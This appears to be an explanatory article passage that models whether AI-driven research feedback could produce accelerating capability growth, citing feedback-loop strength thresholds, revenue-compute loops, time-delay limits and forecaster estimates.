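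Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which the developer spends on computing power and data to make the next models more capable. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. One firm can also buy more chips without raising their price much, which the whole world can't do.

This loop could matter even if research feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own, because the strengths of the loops add up in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. At 9% per ECI point, research feedback has a strength of about 0.56, and the threshold is 1. If each ECI point increased a developer's spending on training compute by about 7%, that increase would add the 0.44 needed to reach the threshold.

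Nobody has measured that figure. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money these companies spend comes from investors, so revenue alone doesn't determine how many chips they can buy. New chips and data centres also take much longer to build than better software. The loop is therefore more likely to matter over several years than over a few months.

Other outside forces slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Obstacles like these make an acceleration less likely, but they don't invalidate an upper bound.

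The speed-up may also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic value. A developer could get much faster at raising benchmark scores in programming and mathematics, where it can check answers automatically, while its models improved at their usual pace in work that is harder to judge. We could infer little about either rate of improvement from a bound on algorithmic efficiency.

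### What fixed delays can limit

A limit based on time doesn't need historical exponents. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, the technology level stays finite, but it can still grow extremely fast. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the current level, so a level of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. With three-month rounds, that is about an 1,800-fold rise in a year.

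Burtsev derives a tighter limit for small improvements. However much research a developer does, each round can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a round takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Applying this limit requires knowing the reproduction number, but Burtsev says existing evidence does not provide the quantities needed to calculate it.

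For example, suppose each new model takes three months of research and then three months of training. If AI made the research instantaneous but training still took three months, the developer could produce four models a year instead of two. The rate of progress would double if each model brought the same gain as before. But better research could also make each gain larger, and the schedule does not limit how much larger.

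We can't tell how close a developer is to self-sustaining acceleration from its pace of progress. In Burtsev's model, a developer with a large staff and plenty of chips can advance quickly while its reproduction number is below 1. A slower developer can pass 1 with no visible change at first, because the effects grow only slightly in each round. A modest acceleration so far therefore doesn't rule out a larger one.

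In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham consider reasons an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data or computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They also call their calibration very loose and describe it as a first draft.

The statement is consistent with the failure of history to provide a bound, but it is not a forecast. Whitfill and Wu had found that the same data on four laboratories could support opposite conclusions about whether computing power would stop an acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave it 8%.
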